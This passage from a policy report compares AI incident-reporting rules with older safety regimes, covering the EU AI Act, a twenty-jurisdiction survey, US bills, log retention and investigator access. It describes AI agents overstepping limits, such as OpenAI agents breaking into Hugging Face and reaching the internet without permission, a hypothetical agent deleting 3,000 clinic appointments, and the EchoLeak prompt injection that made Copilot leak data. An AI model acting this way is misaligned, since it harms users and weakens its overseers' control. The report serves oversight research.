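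An easier step would be to bring back the monthly "nothing to report" statement that NHTSA dropped in 2025, and require each company to add how it searched for incidents and what share of its vehicles it could monitor. Regulators could then see when a low count came from a carmaker that monitors only 5 percent of its cars. They would also have to stop treating a high count alone as a mark against a company. Instead, they could check a random sample of police or insurance records and penalise companies for crashes they should have found but didn't.

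### Why the comparison can't settle the matter

Seven regimes are too few to distinguish between four explanations, particularly since aviation, which has the best records, combines severe penalties, official custody of the wreckage and many outside witnesses. An airliner crash is also easier to notice than a tumour that a scanning program missed. Medical regulators would still miss most harms that look like ordinary illness even if they copied every NTSB rule.

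The failures in the table are also a biased sample, because it includes only those that someone discovered. Cruise's omission is there because officials watched a video, and the hidden stapler reports are there because journalists investigated them. Regimes with persistent journalists and capable auditors look worse because more of their failures are found. California's AI law has the shortest list of known reporting failures partly because it took effect only in January 2026 and its reports are secret.

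A better test would compare similar incidents under different rules. The air traffic figures come closest, since one agency ran both the centres with automatic detection and the facilities that relied on controllers to report their own errors. A regulator could make a cleaner comparison by applying a new requirement, such as automatic crash notification, to a randomly chosen half of the companies first. It could then check both groups' reports against the same police and hospital records.

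## How AI incident-reporting rules and proposals compare with that record

Lawmakers are writing AI rules without such an experiment, so they have to borrow from older industries. The most complete records in those industries concern incidents that outsiders could see, with evidence that the company couldn't edit. Most AI reporting rules require a company to describe what its own system did, but don't ensure that outsiders can see the incident or that the company can't edit the evidence. Many countries don't require companies to provide a description at all.

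### The EU's two duties

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 55 applies to highly capable models that can do many kinds of task, which the Act calls general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models.

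| | Article 73 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system on the EU market | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk |
| Who receives the report | National authority where the incident happened, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Trigger | A serious incident | A serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; ten for a death; two for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law protecting individuals | "Without undue delay" |
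| Follow-up | A complete report, if the first was incomplete | Set out in stages for companies that signed the Code of Practice |
| Altering the system | Provider must first inform the authorities if this could affect a later evaluation of the causes | No such rule in the reporting clause |

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but it sets specific reporting deadlines for its signatories. Other companies are required only to report "without undue delay". A report filed a year late would surely break that rule, but a company that took three weeks could defend itself, so Schwab and colleagues go too far when they argue that nobody can breach a duty with no stated period. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for Article 55 reports that matches the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).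 Filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

Article 73 also gives regulators seven days after a notification to take appropriate measures. They must immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident, whether or not they act on it.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system, but not to wait for their permission. A company could argue that a routine software update isn't an investigation, so the rule doesn't apply. An airline, by contrast, must generally leave a plane's wreckage alone until the NTSB takes custody.

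It's debatable whether OpenAI's July incident met the EU's definition of a serious incident. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face's website isn't obviously critical infrastructure. But the models reached internal datasets, so a lawyer could argue that the incident seriously harmed property or, if the datasets held personal data, violated rules that protect fundamental rights. At least the EU's definition doesn't require anyone to estimate how much an incident raised the risk of a catastrophe.

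### What applies now

Article 55 is in force. Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026), but the EU has postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 for stand-alone ones. The postponed rules include those that decide which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably has very little to apply to until they take effect.

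Some systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amendments the European Union adopted in July, the Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring program in 2026, leave it unchanged, and use it for years without Article 73 ever applying.

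The Commission was also late. Article 73 required it to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025, but it did not publish a draft until 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

It is unclear whether any company has filed a report under either article. The reporting rules don't require anyone to publish the reports, so the public could not tell a year without serious incidents from a year of confidential filings.

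The Act includes exceptions meant to limit double reporting. If a medical device contains high-risk AI, Article 73 requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because injuries already fall under the EU's device rules. The same limit applies to AI in financial services, where A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives the example of discriminatory loan approvals. This saves work, but a tumour missed by a scanning program is then recorded as a device incident, and the AI's role may be hard to identify.

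### Twenty jurisdictions and 27 reporting provisions

Schwab and colleagues looked for provisions on serious-incident reporting in 19 countries and the EU, leaving out the United States and China. Of their 105 records on the subject, 27 describe a provision that requires or recommends some form of reporting. The other 78 are confirmed absences, meaning that a completed search found no such provision. One country can account for several absences.

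Eight of the twenty jurisdictions impose no duty to report these incidents: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. In France and Germany, the only duties come from EU law.

| Among the 27 provisions | Number |
|---|---|
| Set a definite reporting period | 6 |
| Attach a fine, corrective order or loss of legal protection | 6 |
| Do both | 3 |
| Put the duty on the provider | 9 |
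| Put a binding duty on the provider that is now in force | 3 |

All three provisions in the last row come from the EU. One of the three provisions that combine a period with a consequence is Brazilian, but it covers only generative AI in the courts, where staff have 72 hours to report an adverse event.

Regulators may still learn of AI incidents where no AI-specific reporting duty exists, because companies may have to report them under older rules on cyberattacks, data breaches or financial crime. But those rules can miss incidents with an unfamiliar cause. For example, they may not apply if an AI system gives thousands of people dangerous advice without leaking data or interrupting a service. India and Israel have reduced this problem by adding AI-related events to existing reporting systems. India requires companies to report certain cyber incidents within six hours, and guidelines now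 list AI-assisted exploitation among them.

These figures are counts of provisions, so they can't show which country's regulator knows most about incidents. A regulator with one well-enforced rule could have a better record of incidents than a regulator with five weak rules.

Members of the US Congress have proposed three major bills or drafts on advanced AI, none of which has become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

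The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would do the most to address the problem of evidence, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator at OpenAI might have heard about the agents' improvised message board in May, without waiting for a reportable incident. But the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had similar access and missed the damage, so evaluators would also need to recognise the significance of what they saw. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

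### Near misses, internal use and the risk of a flood

CSET's researchers propose requiring companies to report every AI incident, however mild, along with near misses, which is much more than any of these laws require. The earlier cases support this proposal well. Avride's near-miss records helped it identify the fault behind a series of minor crashes. In another near miss, a Lion Air crew survived the MCAS fault the evening before it killed 189 people.

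A rule that covered every mistake by every chatbot would produce more reports than any regulator could read. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a broader rule burdens both companies and authorities, particularly if people have to review the reports by hand. AI companies' automated monitors already raise many alerts that staff have to check.

Naming specific events can limit the number of reports. In aviation, the NTSB asked for reports of certain collision-avoidance alarms and received 950 in a year, few enough for a retired controller to sort. An AI rule could name a few events, such as an agent using a password nobody gave it, altering its own logs or reaching a network it was supposed to stay off. Companies would still have to notice these events, but they wouldn't have to decide whether one had made a disaster more likely.

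Existing rules on near misses either let the company decide whether to act or are voluntary. The EU's Code of Practice defines a near miss, but a signatory has to act on one only if it has reasonable grounds to think the event seriously undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. South Korea's voluntary guidance asks financial companies to tell their supervisory authority immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the financial system has occurred or may occur. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss anywhere in their survey.

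Small harms that share a cause need a different approach. Resilience rules already require financial firms to group their incidents to look for common causes, and an AI company could do the same and report each group once. But more than half of the FDA summary reports in the *BMJ* study identified no device or use problem, so a grouped report should have to describe the suspected cause as well as give the number of incidents.

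Incidents inside AI companies also matter, but Article 73 covers only systems on the EU market, so it leaves out incidents that a model causes in a laboratory before its release. California's law does cover internal use, but only for incidents that meet its narrow definition. OpenAI has asked California to make monitoring mandatory during training and testing. This would help companies notice such incidents, and a matching reporting requirement would mean they also had to inform the state.

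### A short notice first

Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice followed by a fuller account, which resembles what airlines already send the NTSB. Rules and proposals differ more on what the first report should cover. On the European Commission's template, companies describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave the definitive cause for the final report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed a more detailed form that covers whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether people misused it or relied on it too much. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows.

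Cruise's report suggests asking a few direct questions that someone can answer on the first day: whether the system is still running, whether it did anything else after the first harm, and whether someone has stopped the logs from being deleted. The paralegal at Cruise would have had to find an engineer to answer the second question.

A short notice also helps protect security-sensitive information. A company can tell the authorities that an agent broke in through an unrepaired flaw, and wait until the flaw is fixed to explain how. But the fuller account may never arrive. Article 73 requires a complete report after an incomplete one but gives no deadline for it, so a company could keep saying it was still investigating. Requiring the next report by a fixed date, even if the investigation was unfinished, would make this harder.

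### Keeping the logs and the model

Ezell and colleagues want each report on an AI agent to name the exact version of the model and system, list the tools the agent could use, and give settings such as the random seed. Investigators could then try to reproduce what happened. Companies would keep a fuller record in case investigators asked for it, including the agent's inputs and outputs, the model's written reasoning, the changes made in each new version, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it.

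Ezell and colleagues show why this matters with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public accounts don't establish whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those faults might need different fixes. The model's written reasoning could help distinguish them, though it isn't always a faithful account of how a model reached its answer.

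The recording of the Air Canada near miss was overwritten. A server that deletes AI logs on schedule leaves the same gap in the evidence, which supports keeping AI logs longer.

User privacy is the most serious objection, because these logs contain medical questions, legal problems and private messages. Removing names doesn't fully protect users. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data. Some customers also have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest giving such agreements only to customers who meet strict criteria.

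That would reduce the problem but not remove it. A hospital may have good reasons for not wanting the developer to keep a log, but an agent could still do serious damage there. The hospital could instead keep its own encrypted log, which investigators could examine without the developer receiving patients' conversations.

### Who can demand the evidence

OpenAI chose which weeks METR and Redwood Research could examine, while the NTSB decides for itself what to examine. Ezell and colleagues want AI companies to prepare to give investigators access to the model, on site or through a special connection, if an incident is severe enough to justify it.

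The EU has partly done this. The July amendments let the AI Office enter a company's premises, copy its records, question staff and seal documents. It can order the company to explain its system, give officials access to it and keep any data the officials consider necessary. It may also hire outside experts, which matters because regulators often lack the technical knowledge to investigate an AI agent alone.

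A company that ignores a formal demand can face a penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with €7.3 billion in annual turnover, or €20 million a day, the penalty could reach €1 million a day. An incomplete answer can also lead to a fine, so a company that sent a trimmed video would risk one.

These powers let officials enter only premises in the EU, while OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. They also cover only certain systems, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying model and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. And an order to keep data can't restore logs deleted before it was issued.

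Trade secrets are a poor reason to withhold evidence from investigators, though they are a good reason to limit who else sees it. The AI Office may use the information it collects only to enforce the Act. When it publishes a decision, it must protect confidential information but still name the company and give the main findings. Officials can also read narratives in Tesla's crash reports that the public can't. It is harder to ensure that only the trade secrets themselves are kept confidential.

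### Reports from users, victims and staff

Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew about it, which is the best argument for CSET's proposal to take reports from the public as well. But most victims know much less about computers than Hugging Face does, and Sidhu and colleagues note that there has been little work on helping people without technical knowledge report incidents. Ezell and colleagues mention that people who send OpenAI feedback can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the matching logs. One simple step would be for a regulator's form to ask for the same ID, so that an investigator could request that exact conversation instead of asking the company to search for something similar.

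However, public reports can't replace mandatory ones. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* examined self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. It found 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, reported an average of 170 days after they happened. NHTSA's files contain about 1,500 crashes from a much shorter period. The two sources define incidents differently, but a database that relies on news coverage and public submissions will miss most minor crashes.

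Some harms are too diffuse for anyone to report. A hiring program might slightly lower the scores of thousands of older applicants, each of whom would just get another rejection letter. Incident reports are the wrong tool for finding this kind of harm, and a regulator would do better to require regular comparisons of how the program scores different groups.

For harms that people notice only some of the time, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests having experts judge whether the harm is rare, spreading or established, using incident counts and estimates of how much people use the technology. Those estimates can be very rough. For deepfake fraud, the paper used the number of people who had bookmarked popular deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub, though many of them may never have deceived anyone.

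Employees can report what neither victims nor officials see. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers who test AI models. About half of air traffic controllers' confidential reports described events missing from the FAA's official database, which supports this recommendation. At an AI company, an engineer who saw agents reach the internet without permission could tell the regulator even if managers thought the tests should continue.

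India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database with no threat of penalty for reporting. That protection is sensible for an engineer who admits a mistake, but giving it to a company that hid the mistake for six months would remove one of the few reasons to report on time.

### What the public could see

Ezell and colleagues suggest that authorities publish some of the incident data or regular trend reports, because otherwise only a few officials would know whether an investigation was done well. The FDA's hidden stapler reports are the strongest case for publication, since the agency began its safety review soon after journalists exposed them.

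California plans to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Because so few companies build frontier models, readers will probably guess whose model was involved in any incident described in detail, and a summary vague enough to prevent that may not be much use.

The state could publish a few facts about each report, such as when the incident happened, when the company learned of it, when the company reported it, the type of harm, and whether a full account followed. These facts would not reveal how a model works. Researchers used little more than dates to find hundreds of thousands of late medical-device reports. A list like this would show which companies report late and which never send the fuller account, though not what a company had left out.

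### An agent deletes a client's records

In a hypothetical case, a software firm sells an appointment system to dental clinics and runs a customer-service agent built on another company's model. On 1 March, a receptionist at one clinic asks the agent to merge two duplicate entries for a patient. The agent merges them, then deletes 3,000 old appointments wrongly classed as duplicates. Nobody notices until 18 March, when the clinic prepares its invoices and complains to the firm.

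The firm is the operator and the clinic is its client. The model's developer keeps logs for 30 days.

| Evidence | Model developer | Software firm | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receptionist's request | Until 31 March | Yes | Perhaps a screenshot |
| The firm's standing instructions to the agent | Until 31 March | Yes | No |
| The model's written reasoning | Until 31 March | Perhaps a summary | No |
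| How the model was trained and updated | Yes | No | No |
| Whether the agent had permission to delete | No | Yes | No |
| The database's record of the deletion | No | Yes | No |
| What the loss did to patients and income | No | No | Yes |

Each party could give a true account that favours itself. The firm could write that the agent was carrying out a merge the client had requested. The developer could reply that the firm had let the agent delete records without asking a person first. The clinic could say that it asked for one merge and lost 3,000 appointments. To find out why the agent kept deleting, an investigator would need the model's reasoning from the developer and the database record from the firm.

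The current rules would probably produce very little of this:

| Rule or proposal | Likely result |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Nothing, because an ordinary customer-service agent probably isn't high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A report from the developer, if its model has systemic risk, it hears about the deletion, and the loss counts as serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing, because nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion |
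| EU data-protection law | Possibly a notice within 72 hours about the lost patient data, with little about the model |
| Mandatory reports of all incidents | A report with technical details, written by one of the companies |
| Retained logs and model versions | The developer's and firm's records, if an investigator asks for them |
| Reports from victims | The clinic's account, with a conversation ID if the form asks for one |
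| An investigator with powers like the NTSB's | Evidence from all three parties, if it still exists |

A more serious outcome would change some of these answers. Suppose the deleted appointments included an allergy note, and a dentist then gave the patient a drug that put her in hospital. The harm would be serious enough for Article 73, but the article would still apply only if the agent was high-risk. California's law might apply if the model was a frontier model and the deletion counted as a loss of control.

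Even if Article 73 did apply, the firm could report on time and the regulator could still request the log too late. The firm learned of the deletion on 18 March, so it would have until 2 April to report. The developer's server would erase the model's reasoning on 31 March, two days before that deadline.

The firm could prevent this by telling the developer on 18 March to keep the log. For high-risk systems, the amended AI Act requires a provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier will give. That agreement would be a good place to require the developer to save the relevant logs as soon as anyone reports harm. The clinic's agent probably isn't high-risk, so the firm would have to ask for this clause on its own initiative.
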